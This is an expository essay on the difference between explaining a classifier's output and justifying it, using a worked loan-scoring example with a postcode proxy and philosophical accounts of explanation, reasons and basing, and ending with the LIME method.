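# Explaining a classifier's decision and giving a rationale for it

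## Two questions about one prediction

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a loan application as approved or refused. Most classifiers turn facts about the case, called features, into a single number, called the score, and then compare the score with a threshold that someone has chosen. When the result feeds a decision with serious effects on a person, as in lending, medicine, hiring or criminal justice, that person may well ask why the classifier produced it, and so may the doctor or loan officer who has to act on it.

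"Why did the bank refuse this application?" has two kinds of answer. An output explanation identifies which input features or internal components of the model causally contributed to the output (its drivers) and how they combined. A rationale gives the grounds for the conclusion in words a person can read. Computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers have all separated the two, in terms that only partly match. Their versions share the idea that finding what drove an output and putting it into words for somebody are separate tasks, so a person can do the first well and the second badly. "Two-stage account" is a convenient label for this idea, though no single theory has that name.

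### A loan model

Take a bank that scores each applicant's risk of default from three features: the number of missed payments *m*, the ratio of debt to income *d*, and a postcode flag *p*, which is 1 for addresses in areas that the bank has marked as risky and 0 elsewhere. The numbers are invented. The model adds the features up with fixed weights,

$$z = -2.2 + 0.8m + 3.0d + 1.5p,$$

and passes the sum through the logistic function,

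$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The bank refuses when *s* is above 0.5, which happens exactly when *z* is above 0. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, describe a credit system of the same shape, and they add that most so-called decision tools only recommend. Where a loan officer can overrule the score, an output explanation covers the score and leaves the officer's own choice unexplained. Here the bank simply follows the threshold.

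An applicant has one missed payment, a debt ratio of 0.4 and an address in a marked postcode. Her score is 0.786 and the bank refuses her. Rerunning the formula with one change at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the application | *z* | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.786 | Refused |
| Clear the postcode flag | −0.2 | 0.450 | Approved |
| Remove the missed payment | 0.5 | 0.622 | Refused |
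| Remove the debt | 0.1 | 0.525 | Refused |
| Remove the missed payment and the debt | −0.7 | 0.332 | Approved |

Every row below the first is a counterfactual, the same model run on an applicant who differs in a stated way. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a counterfactual explanation in the usual way, as the smallest change to the feature values that would change the prediction to a chosen alternative. Its example is a traveller who would have caught the train by reaching the platform fifteen minutes earlier. If "smallest" means changing the fewest features, the only such change for this applicant is to the flag. The flag also limits what she can achieve by changing her other features. In a marked postcode, one missed payment means refusal at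 any level of debt, but outside one she could have a debt ratio of up to 0.467 and still get the loan.

US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, so the bank writes to her: "We refused your application because of a missed payment and your level of debt." Both factors raised her score, and lenders ordinarily accept both as reasons for caution, so nothing in the letter is false. But the bank has left out the only factor that would change the result by itself. If she relies on the letter, pays off every debt and applies again, she will score 0.525 and be refused again.

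The letter is partly right. The missed payment and the debt did make a difference, because without them her score would have fallen to 0.332. But they don't justify refusal by the bank's own standard. An applicant with the same missed payment and debt but no flag scores 0.450, and the bank lends to her.

Whether the flag is a bad reason to refuse the applicant depends on what it stands in for. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) warns that neutral-looking data can bring race or gender into a credit score unnoticed. He also points to the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to assess applicants on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If the flag tracks the ethnic make-up of an area and contains no information about this applicant's own finances, few people would defend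 it as a reason to refuse her.

The table is a local explanation, which accounts for one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. Phillips and colleagues use logistic regression, the bank's type of model, to show how one formula can supply both. The coefficients describe the model for everybody, and putting one person's values into the formula explains one output. The two explanations can give quite different impressions. Debt has the largest coefficient in the bank's formula, but a customer leaflet that truthfully put debt first would not help this applicant see that her postcode had tipped the decision.

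The trouble does not come from opacity either. Researchers call a model a black box when its inner workings are too complex to follow or when its owner keeps them hidden, two cases that Tajouri and colleagues distinguish. A large neural network is a black box in the first sense, so analysts need special tools to explain it, such as attribution methods, which assign each feature a share of the output. The bank's formula fits on one line, and any of its analysts could have produced the table in a few minutes, but the bank could still have sent that letter. Even this simple formula is a black box to the applicant, because the bank has shown her only the letter.

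### Finding out and conveying

The analyst's table and the bank's letter match two stages of work that Dhurandhar, a researcher at IBM, describes in a short 2020 essay, *Explaining the Explainable AI*. Dhurandhar conjectures that explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of models understandable to people, divides into these stages. In the first, someone uncovers what is really happening in the model. In the second, someone conveys that information to a user in a form the user can understand.

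He thinks the first stage is fairly easy to state mathematically. An analyst can build a simple proxy for the model and measure how closely its outputs match the model's, either near one case or across all cases. The second stage is hard to state this way because nobody has an objective description of an individual's mind, so researchers rely on user studies. Many existing methods mix the two stages. They search for a small set of features that reproduces the decision, and they keep the set small based on a guess about how much a reader can handle.

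When the stages are separate, the first doesn't have to produce anything readable, so an analyst can use intermediate models of any complexity and simplify only at the end. Dhurandhar illustrates this with a fifth-degree polynomial as the black box and random noise on the first fifth of its predictions. Fitting a straight line to it directly gives a mean squared error of 2.29. Fitting a cubic first, and then a line to the cubic, cuts the error by more than half, and the final line is just as simple. One toy curve is weak evidence about real models, but it shows that requiring readable output can hurt the search for drivers.

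Dhurandhar also denies that causal knowledge gets anyone past the first stage. A full causal graph of a complicated system may be too large for a person to read, and its nodes may be internal quantities that mean nothing to a user, so someone would still have to convey what it shows in terms the user understands.

Miller (2017) reaches a similar conclusion in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things. He distinguishes two processes and a product. In the cognitive process, a person identifies the causes of an event and selects some of them as the explanation, which is the product. In the social process, the explainer conveys that knowledge to someone else, usually through interaction, so that the other person understands the causes well enough. Miller considers extracting and displaying a chain of causes to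 be causal attribution, which is not necessarily explanation. He complains that much work in explainable AI stops there, at what is often the easiest part.

Miller and Dhurandhar place selection at different stages, though. Miller makes it part of the cognitive process, because people almost never want the complete cause of anything and a good explainer picks one or two causes out of very many. Dhurandhar treats trimming for a reader as part of the second stage. The bank's letter failed at selection. On Dhurandhar's scheme, the bank found the factors behind its decision but conveyed them badly, while on Miller's it went wrong before it started writing. It matters little which description is better, but anyone who claims to have solved "the first stage" should say who chose the factors on the list, and for whom.

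NIST published two reports in 2021 that draw this distinction in two more ways. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes explanation from interpretation. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, usually in technical detail and for people who may want to repair the system. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

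Broniatowski's example of a refused rental application is similar to the loan case. An analyst explains the refusal by putting the applicant's values into a logistic regression and observing that the predicted probability of success falls below the threshold. A human assessor interprets it by concluding that an applicant with no rental history is a risk, from which the applicant can infer that she needs to build one up. Here the interpretation identifies the feature that contributes most to the score. In the loan case, a loan officer would naturally cite the missed payment and the fair amount of debt, but neither feature decided the outcome.

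Phillips and colleagues describe properties of an explanation, whereas Dhurandhar describes stages. An explanation is *meaningful* if its intended recipient understands it. It has *explanation accuracy* if it correctly reflects the reason for generating the output, or the system's process. Phillips and colleagues say explicitly that an explanation can have the first property without the second. They also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment was right. Even if the refused applicant would have defaulted, the bank's letter would be no more accurate as an explanation. Phillips and colleagues accept that a short account for a lay reader will lose detail that an expert would want, but this doesn't justify leaving out the postcode, which the bank could have named in one clause.

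Broniatowski and Miller use "explanation" in conflicting senses. Broniatowski means a technical account of a mechanism, while Miller means the whole process of telling somebody why. Miller also treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same thing, but Broniatowski's report sets out to distinguish them.

### Reporting and justifying

In Dhurandhar's wording, the second stage conveys what the first one found. This is a reporting rationale, in which the writer claims to tell the reader what drove the output. A justifying rationale gives the reader grounds for accepting the conclusion without claiming anything about how the model reached it. Both are readable and tend to contain the word "because", so it is easy to ask for one and receive the other.

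Several authors consider the difference fundamental. Miller writes that a justification explains why a decision is good and is not necessarily meant to describe the actual process. For Tajouri and colleagues, an explanation describes how a decision came about, whereas a justification gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) reports that Henin and Le Métayer also consider the two different in kind. Górski borrows from the philosophy of science the distinction between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a result) and the context of justification (what supports it). Górski argues that a technical explanation without a legal justification leaves a consumer who has applied for credit without effective protection. Philosophers of action make a related distinction between the reason for which someone acted and the reasons that favour the act.

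An explanation of a decision can turn into a rationale for it within a single example. Broniatowski describes a classifier that estimates whether a throat infection is bacterial from symptoms such as fever, cough and swollen lymph nodes. It puts one patient's probability at 5 to 10 per cent and recommends no antibiotics. The explanation lists coefficients and symptoms and ends with the probability. The interpretation gives the physician three considerations: antibiotics would almost certainly not help, they could have unpleasant side effects, and needless prescriptions could harm other people. This is good medical reasoning, but side effects and harm to others are not among the model's inputs. They may have influenced whoever set the threshold, but here they serve to justify the recommendation, not to explain what the program computed about this patient.

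The choice of audience can have the same effect. Tajouri and colleagues find in the literature that explanations for experts serve debugging and validation, while explanations for lay readers aim to justify decisions or build trust. If explanations are divided this way, the applicant is the person least likely to get a report. Miller recognizes the conflict of interest but is surprisingly untroubled by it. If the explainer's goal is trust, he writes, persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than giving its true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better. That may be defensible when the aim is to get a patient to take a useful drug, but it is much harder to defend when a bank is explaining its decision to an applicant who is considering whether to challenge it.

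A writer can try to explain a prediction and give a rationale for it at the same time. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) observe that users of older rule-based systems could often judge a conclusion from the rules behind it, but that this no longer works for models only a specialist can follow. Their program writes a short narrative about the evidence without describing how the model works. It chooses and labels each piece of evidence by that feature's measured effect on the prediction and its usual importance in the model, so the rationale is tied to what the model computed.

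"Justification" has another sense that is easy to confuse with these. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses the word to mean defending the use of a model at all, for everyone it might affect. A bank could show that its model predicts defaults reliably across the whole population and still have no good reason to give this applicant for the decision in her own case.

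An account is faithful if it is accurate about what drove the output. Its grounds are good if they are the kind a lender may properly weigh. These properties are independent, so there are four combinations. The table below uses the refused applicant, A, and a second applicant, B, who also has one missed payment but has a debt ratio of 0.6 and no postcode flag. B scores 0.599. The bank refuses B too, and would have approved B without the missed payment or without the debt.

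| Account | Grounds | Letter from the bank | What drove the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Good | To B: "We refused your application because of a missed payment and your level of debt." | The missed payment and the debt, each of them necessary for the refusal |
| Faithful | Bad | To A: "We refused your application because of your postcode. With your missed payment and debt, we would have approved you at an unmarked address." | All three features, with the flag alone able to reverse the result |
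| Unfaithful | Good | To A: "We refused your application because of a missed payment and your level of debt." | All three features; the letter omits the flag |
| Unfaithful | Bad | To A: "We refused your application because of your surname." | All three features; surname is not an input |

The letter that faithfully reports bad grounds embarrasses the bank but helps A, because it shows her that she has something to contest. Górski likewise points out that an applicant who learns that a model discriminates by age can use that knowledge in later legal proceedings. The surname letter would also give A something to object to, but she and any investigator would then be looking for a fault that the model does not have.

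The unfaithful letter that gives A good grounds for refusal has the same wording as B's letter. Clearing the debt would get B the loan, but A still wouldn't get one if she cleared hers. Neither of them can tell from the text which case is theirs, and a regulator who reads both letters without running the model can't tell either.

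## Explaining, justifying and acting for a reason

The bank sent A and B the same sentence, but the "because" was accurate only in B's case. Philosophers have drawn several distinctions that help describe what went wrong in A's case. These distinctions differ in more than name, and philosophers drew most of them with scientists, jurors and ordinary decisions in mind.

### Why it happened and why anyone should believe it

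In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel separates two kinds of why-question. An explanation-seeking question takes it for granted that something is so and asks what accounts for it, as in "Why do the planets move in elliptical orbits?" A reason-seeking question, which he also calls epistemic, asks for evidence that a claim is true, without taking its truth for granted. A listener might ask one after hearing that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, or that a man must have died of a heart attack.

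"Why did the bank refuse A?" is an explanation-seeking question, because nobody doubts that the bank refused her. "Why think A will default?" is a reason-seeking question, and it makes sense even if she will repay the loan in full. Her missed payment and her debt are some evidence that she will default, regardless of what the model did with them.

Hempel argues that the two questions are related asymmetrically. A good explanation of an event always provides grounds for believing that the event occurred, even if nobody needs them, but good grounds for believing something often don't explain it. For example, experimental data can strongly support the claim that the electrical resistance of metals rises with temperature without showing why it does.

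The claim that explanations supply grounds follows from his theory of what an explanation is. On the deductive-nomological model, an explanation is an argument of the form

$$C_1, \ldots, C_k,\; L_1, \ldots, L_r \;\vdash\; E,$$

where the *C*s state particular facts, the *L*s state general laws, and the sentence *E*, which describes the event, follows from them logically. His example comes from John Dewey, who noticed while washing up that soap bubbles crept out from under hot tumblers he had stood upside down on a plate, and later went back in. The particular facts are that the glass was hot, the trapped air was cool and there was a soapy film around the rims. Add the gas laws and the laws of heat exchange, and it follows that the bubbles grow and then shrink. Anyone who had known the premises early enough could have predicted it. Where the laws are only statistical, Hempel asks that the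 premises make the event reasonably probable.

The bank's formula can stand in for the laws here. It isn't a law of nature, but it determines what the result would have been for other values. Hempel, following Nelson Goodman, uses support for such "what if" claims to tell laws from coincidences. The letter to B then passes, because one missed payment and a debt ratio of 0.6 imply refusal under the formula. The letter to A fails, because one missed payment and a debt ratio of 0.4 imply only that her score was at least 0.450.

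Hempel calls this sort of failure a partial explanation. Freud once wrote an October date in his September notes and put the slip down to a wish that a patient due in October would come sooner. Even if there were a law that slips of the pen express wishes, the wish would imply only that Freud's slip would express it, not that he would write that particular date. Hempel complains that such accounts are presented as explaining more than they do. He objects less to explanations that leave out what everyone takes for granted, as when a cook says the butter melted because it was in a hot pan. The bank can't use that excuse, since A had no reason to take a postcode flag for granted.

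Michael Scriven argued against the idea that every explanation gives grounds for expecting the event. Only syphilis causes paresis, a form of paralysis, but few people with syphilis develop it. Scriven thought a doctor could explain a patient's paresis by his earlier syphilis, even though she would have thought paresis unlikely beforehand. Hempel replied that a necessary condition doesn't explain an event by itself, because otherwise buying a ticket would explain winning the Irish sweepstakes. If Scriven is right, a good answer to either of the two questions can fail to answer the other. The dispute hardly affects the bank's formula, where a full list of inputs always implies the output, but it matters for explaining why one borrower defaulted when most people with the same record repay.

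### Discovery and justification

In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) examines how scientists' reasoning looks on paper. He leaves the description of actual thinking, which he says is vague and skips steps, to psychology. The theory of knowledge works instead with a "rational reconstruction", a logical sequence that replaces the real steps between a thinker's starting point and conclusion. He compares how a mathematician finds a theorem with how she publishes it, and calls these the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification". In a passage quoted in Genot's *The Fall of Reichenbach* (2014), Reichenbach assigns discovery to psychology and leaves only justification to the logic of science.

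Many later writers use the two contexts to draw a simpler contrast, between how someone reached a claim and what supports it, as Górski does for credit decisions. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach’s Contexts*, argues that Reichenbach meant something else. He gave philosophy the tasks of describing scientific arguments, criticizing them and advising scientists. On her reading, the two contexts separate psychology only from the descriptive task. A rational reconstruction sets out a scientist's argument in tidy form, possibly including its mistakes, and criticism comes afterwards. Aufrecht takes this as further evidence that the distinction has no single, easily understood meaning.

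Her reading identifies something between a log of the computation and a defence of the result. Reichenbach says that a reconstruction isn't arbitrary, and that "the postulate of correspondence" ties it to the actual thinking. If the bank had written to A that her missed payment, her debt and her postcode together put her over its limit, that sentence would look like nothing in the program, but it would have the right starting points and the right conclusion. The letter she received leaves out a starting point, which can't be justified as tidying. The postulate doesn't settle harder cases, such as a summary that keeps the three largest of fifty factors, because it doesn't specify how close the correspondence has to be.

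### What it takes to explain an output

Deducing something from a general rule isn't enough to explain it. Salmon points out in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* that on Hempel's account an explanation is an argument. In Salmon's best-known counterexample, a man regularly takes his wife's contraceptive pills. No man who regularly takes them becomes pregnant, so he doesn't become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills had nothing to do with it. The bank could similarly tell B, "We refuse every applicant who has one missed payment, a debt ratio of 0.6 and a surname," even though having a surname had nothing to do with the refusal.

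Salmon's remedy was to tie explanation to what physically happens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes Hempel's theory as dealing only with logical form, without mentioning any physical connection between the facts and the event, whereas Salmon requires real processes and entities. On this causal-mechanical view, explaining an output means tracing the computation that produced it, so the explanation excludes the surname because the program never uses it.

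For a neural network, though, the trace runs through an enormous number of internal quantities, and the theory gives little guidance on which of them to mention to a customer. It deals much more with finding drivers than with conveying them. In an address to American philosophers, Salmon (1978) set aside other kinds of why-question and warned that confusing them with requests for scientific explanation sows "the seeds of endless philosophical confusion".

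James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) bases explanation on interventions rather than on processes, as Salmon had. Roughly, a factor explains an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome, when the change is made in a way that affects the outcome only through that factor. A good explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different. The table of changes to A's application is an explanation of this kind. An analyst can produce such an explanation for a classifier that she can query but not inspect, and the result is close to something A could use.

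Anyone using this test has to specify the intervention. Clearing the flag in A's file changes one number, whereas moving house would also change her rent and perhaps, before long, her debt. The table covers only the change to the file.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, which argues at length against methods that explain complex models after the fact. For them, an explanation concerns what would change if someone manipulated a variable, and attributions that only report associations are hints for forming hypotheses. They add that causal methods don't solve the problem, because they need assumptions about hidden common causes and measurement that are often hard to meet in deep learning.

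In Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic theory, set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), an explanation is an answer to a why-question. A why-question has a topic, a set of alternatives with which the asker contrasts the topic, and a standard for what counts as a relevant answer. "Why did the bank refuse A?" states only the topic. If A wants to know why the bank refused her when it would lend to somebody with the same missed payment and debt at an unmarked address, the answer is the flag. If she wants to know why it refused her and approved her neighbour, who lives in the same marked street and has no debt or missed payments, the answer is her missed payment and her debt, which is almost word for word what the bank wrote. On this view, the bank's letter is a correct answer to a why-question, but the bank chose that question without telling her.

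An analyst can't pick out the relevant drivers until someone has fixed the contrast, so the audience matters before the search begins as well as after. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that explanations of one output are almost never unique, most obviously when they are contrastive, since anyone can produce arbitrarily many counterfactual cases. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no real limit on the standard of relevance, so that with a suitable standard almost any truth could explain almost anything. This matters in lending because a lender who picks the contrast in private can always pick a flattering one. Stating the contrast in the letter would do much to prevent this.

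### A risky score and a risky person

"Why is this applicant high risk?" can be a question about the model or about the applicant, and in either case it can be what Hempel calls explanation-seeking or reason-seeking. The four readings have quite different answers for A.

| Subject | Asking for an explanation | Asking for grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score | Why did the model score A at 0.786? Her three values and the formula. | Why believe that it did? The bank's log, or a rerun. |
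| A's own prospects | Why would A be likely to default? Perhaps unstable work or an illness in the family, neither of which is in the file. | Why believe that she is? Her record, and how similar borrowers have fared. |

Afroogh and colleagues argue that explainable AI, by default, explains the model and not the world, and that people easily confuse the two. Their example is LIME, a tool that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour nearby. If LIME highlights age in a loan decision, this doesn't show that age affects creditworthiness. Age might be a proxy for something else, or the model might have learned a bias from old lending records.

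Some features have no statistical relation to default, but the model uses them to correct other features that do. For example, a model might subtract the part of another predictor that merely varies with age. Age would then rank as important to the score even though older and younger people default at the same rate. A customer who learned that age had mattered to her score would almost certainly draw the wrong conclusion.

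Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, recounts a medical example. A system might detect a correlation between asthma and better recovery from pneumonia. Asthma then explains why the model predicts a lower risk for these patients, but they probably recover better because doctors treat them more aggressively. A hospital that took the correlation at face value might cut back the treatment that produced it.

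### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose a human loan officer makes the decision. A consideration that counts in favour of refusing is a normative reason, even if the officer never thinks of it. The consideration the officer acts on is a motivating reason. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), treats counting in favour of something as the basic idea, which nobody can usefully define in simpler terms. Jonathan Dancy, in *Practical Reality* (2000), holds that "normative" and "motivating" mark two questions about reasons rather than two sorts of reason. An applicant's debt, for example, can both count in favour of refusal and be what the officer acts on.

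Some causes of an action are not reasons of either sort. Afroogh and colleagues mention people who say they chose a seat for its comfort or the lighting when their dominant hand determined the choice, and describe this as a divergence between motivating and explanatory reasons. Whether comfort was a motivating reason surely depends on when the person thought of it. Someone who sat down thinking that the seat looked comfortable acted on that thought, even if her handedness explains why the seat appealed to her. Someone who thought of comfort only when asked did not choose the seat for that reason.

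Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" points out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. A loan officer might know that an applicant's debts are far too high, but refuse him because she dislikes his accent. The debts are still a good reason to refuse him, so if explaining an action only meant matching it to a good reason, her case would look the same as that of a colleague who refused him because of the debts. Davidson concluded that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action. He challenged anyone who disagreed to explain the difference between having a reason and acting because of it in some other way.

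Hempel had a related complaint about the philosopher William Dray, who thought that to explain an action is to show that it was appropriate. Hempel objected that showing this gives no grounds for believing that the person did it. He wanted two further premises, that the person was rational and that rational people in such a situation do in fact act that way.

Causation alone isn't quite enough to make something a person's reason for acting, as Davidson himself later showed. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. He realizes that he could let go, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the man to fall, but he didn't let go for that reason. Philosophers still disagree about how a desire and belief must cause an action for the person to be acting for that reason.

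### The juror and the lawyer

The same distinction applies to beliefs. Epistemologists say that a person has propositional justification for a belief when her evidence supports it, and that the belief is doxastically justified when she also holds it on the basis of that evidence. The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reason for which she holds it.

A juror hears sound evidence that the defendant is guilty, but ignores it and votes to convict because she despises people of his ethnic group. She has propositional justification for believing him guilty, but her belief lacks doxastic justification. If asked, she could recite the evidence, and everything she said would be true. She is better placed than the bank was with A in that her evidence meets the court's standard, while A's missed payment and debt don't meet the bank's. She is worse placed in that the evidence played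 no part in her vote, while the missed payment and debt helped to push up the score.

In 1971 Keith Lehrer published a case meant to refute the obvious account of basing, which is that a belief is based on whatever causes or sustains it. A lawyer defends a man whom everybody believes guilty of eight murders. The lawyer has complete faith in tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that his client didn't commit the eighth. He goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated but conclusive line of reasoning that clears the man of that murder. The crimes are so horrible that nobody else can bring themselves to accept the proof, and without the cards he couldn't either. His faith causes and sustains the belief, and the proof contributes nothing causally. Lehrer maintains that the lawyer nevertheless knows that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, because he has the proof.

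Many epistemologists reject that verdict, saying that the lawyer, much like the juror, has an excellent argument but believes its conclusion for a terrible reason. Lehrer's defenders can answer that the juror ignored her evidence, whereas the lawyer has worked through his and sees that it proves his conclusion. If seeing this is enough to base a belief on the evidence, a person could correctly name as her basis a reason that played no part in causing her belief. Whether it is enough is a hard question about people, but the answer doesn't help the bank, because its formula can't understand a proof. The missed payment and debt can be the basis of a refusal only by causing it.

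### When either factor would have been enough

In the cases so far, the illegitimate factor either determined the decision or had no effect on it. A third applicant, C, has one missed payment, a debt ratio of 0.8 and an address in a flagged postcode. We assume that her debt is a legitimate factor and that the postcode flag is not, because it is a proxy for ethnicity.

| Change to C's application | *z* | Score | Result |
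|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.924 | Refused |
| Clear the postcode flag | 1.0 | 0.731 | Refused |
| Remove the debt | 0.1 | 0.525 | Refused |
| Remove the missed payment | 1.7 | 0.846 | Refused |
| Clear the flag and remove the debt | −1.4 | 0.198 | Approved |

Given her missed payment, either the debt or the flag would have been enough for a refusal. No single change reverses the result. An analyst who tests one factor at a time and counts only reversals would have to report that nothing caused the refusal, which is absurd.

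Hempel discusses a physical case with this structure. Someone heats a copper rod while stretching it, and the rod gets longer. There is a law that copper rods lengthen when heated, and another that they lengthen under stress. He calls such an event overdetermined, and thinks either law conclusively explains the fact that the rod lengthened. Neither explains *how much* it lengthened, which requires both factors and a law for their joint effect.

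By that standard, the bank may explain C's refusal by her missed payment and debt alone, since they imply it at any address. It could equally cite her missed payment and her postcode, which imply it at any level of debt. Both explanations meet the standard, so the bank has no logical reason to choose the more embarrassing one. An explanation of her *score* of 0.924, however, must include the flag, which contributed 1.5 of the 2.5 points above the threshold. If the bank also used scores to set interest rates or to decide which refusals to review, her exact score would matter a good deal.

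Woodward's account of what caused a particular event handles the refusal better than one-at-a-time testing does. It lets the analyst hold a backup factor at a value it didn't actually have, as long as the original result still holds. If the debt is set to zero, the bank still refuses C, but clearing the flag as well gets her approved, so the flag counts as a cause. Clearing the flag first and then setting the debt to zero shows that the debt is a cause too.

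The bank's refusal of C is defensible in a way that its refusal of A wasn't, because a fair model without the flag would also have refused C. But a letter that mentions only her missed payment and debt would mislead her, as the letter to A did, because clearing the debt wouldn't get her the loan.

### Whether a classifier has reasons

A classifier has drivers, but Zerilli argues that people may often also explain it the way they explain each other, by beliefs and aims. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can use physics (the physical stance), rely on how the parts are supposed to work, as with a diagram of a chainsaw (the design stance), or treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). The intentional stance works well against a chess computer. Assuming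 that the computer knows the rules and wants to win narrows its next move to a few candidates, and going through its code would take far longer.

Zerilli applies this to a neural network that scores prisoners for parole from 80 input variables. Its "beliefs" include the facts in the prisoner's file and the generalizations it learned in training, and its aim is to assign a risk score. Suppose it has learned that prisoners are high risk if they committed an offence above 8 on a ten-point scale when they were over 21, or if they have many previous episodes or have behaved badly. Anyone can then predict that it will score a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with a category 7 offence as low risk. Zerilli admits the example is simplistic, but he points to a real tool with 137 variables whose results Dressel and Farid could predict from little more than age and previous convictions.

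Zerilli doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs. He thinks it is enough that something in the network plays the same role in predicting its behaviour that a belief plays in predicting a person's. He also appeals to parity between machines and people. When a council bans tall buildings, people judge the decision by the two or three considerations that weighed with most of its members, without asking for scans of their brains. If a machine takes over a job like that, Zerilli would hold it to the same standard unless someone gave a reason not to.

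For Zerilli, an explanation has to predict the system's behaviour much better than chance, and the factors it cites must have been "in fact operative", so it can't be just whichever argument sounds best. A decision can also have the right form and still be bad. In a well-known demonstration, researchers used LIME to show that an image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Put in terms of belief, it took snow to indicate a wolf, saw snow and concluded "wolf". Zerilli likes the case because the explanation contains everything a person needs to reject the classification.

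Zerilli's definition of "operative" is too weak. He defines it as the set of factors from which someone could reliably predict the same outcome if events were replayed, but factors that merely correlate with the outcome can pass that test without affecting it. In his own example, a model predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race, but race is not an input. An explanation that cites race might predict the scores well. He concedes that it would be "in some measure misleading", but still counts it as valuable because it picks up a real correlation. It may be valuable to somebody studying the justice system, but it is false as an account of what produced the score. It fails Woodward's test because the file has no entry for race to change. Zerilli could simply adopt this stricter test, since some of the techniques he praises already vary one feature while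 holding the others constant.

On the opposing view, a classifier's decisions have causes but no motivating reasons. A motivating reason is something that an agent takes to favour an action. The bank's program adds 1.5 to a sum because of A's postcode, but it doesn't take the postcode to favour anything. The climber example shows that even someone with real desires and beliefs can be moved by them without acting for a reason. Afroogh and colleagues also object to the vocabulary because of its effects. They argue that talk of belief and reasoning invites users to project human rationality onto statistical operations, and that the resulting stories can be coherent but false.

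Zerilli answers that the vocabulary only has to be useful. It may be useful for a large network, but this defends it as a tool for prediction and leaves open whether the network ever acted for a reason. It isn't useful for the bank's formula, because the arithmetic is shorter. Zerilli expects fuller accounts from simpler systems, and he accepts that knowing what a system "believes" doesn't help much when nobody can make sense of the correlation behind the belief.

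Davidson's challenge doesn't depend on the outcome. We can ask whether any good ground cited in a rationale caused the output, even if the program has no motives. The bank's letter to A was inaccurate in much the same way as the officer's excuse about debts would be, although the model was not concealing a motive.

The people who build and use the model do have motivating reasons, for instance for including the postcode or acting on the score. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that holding anyone responsible for a decision made with AI support often requires a human who is directly responsible for that particular decision, and that she can't be responsible for it unless she has access to an explanation of the system's recommendation. They think explanations in terms of reasons suit this purpose especially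 well, and they test this idea on a case where the human and the system disagree.

Suppose a loan officer who can overrule the model thinks A should get the loan. A list of coefficients gives the officer little basis for challenging the model's recommendation to refuse it. If she learns that the recommendation depends on A's postcode, she can decide that this is a poor reason and approve the loan. If the system cites only the missed payment and the debt, she will probably defer to it, and will then have to answer for a refusal without having seen the factor that decided it.

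## Finding what drove the output

An analyst at the bank can see what drove A's refusal from one line of arithmetic. She can't do this for a model with thousands of features or billions of internal weights, so she has to experiment on it. She can relate the model's output to its input features, which only requires being able to run it. Or she can look for the internal components that mattered, which requires full access and much more work.

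### A simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which works from outside. LIME describes a case as a set of things that are present or absent, such as the words in an email. It makes thousands of altered copies with some of those things removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more. Formally, it looks for

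$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{u} \pi_x(u)\,\bigl(f(u) - g(u')\bigr)^2,$$

where *f* is the classifier, *x* the case and *g* a candidate from a family *G* of simple models, usually linear ones. Each *u* is an altered copy and *u′* is its description in terms of what is present. The weight π<sub>x</sub>(*u*) shrinks as the copy gets further from *x*. The term Ω penalizes complexity, and for text it rules out any *g* that uses more than a fixed number of words.

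The first term measures how badly *g* mimics the classifier near *x*. The second reflects a guess about how much a reader can take in. Adding the two terms mixes the stages in the way Dhurandhar criticizes.

The method can still be very useful, because it can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the most important words, though none of them has anything to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

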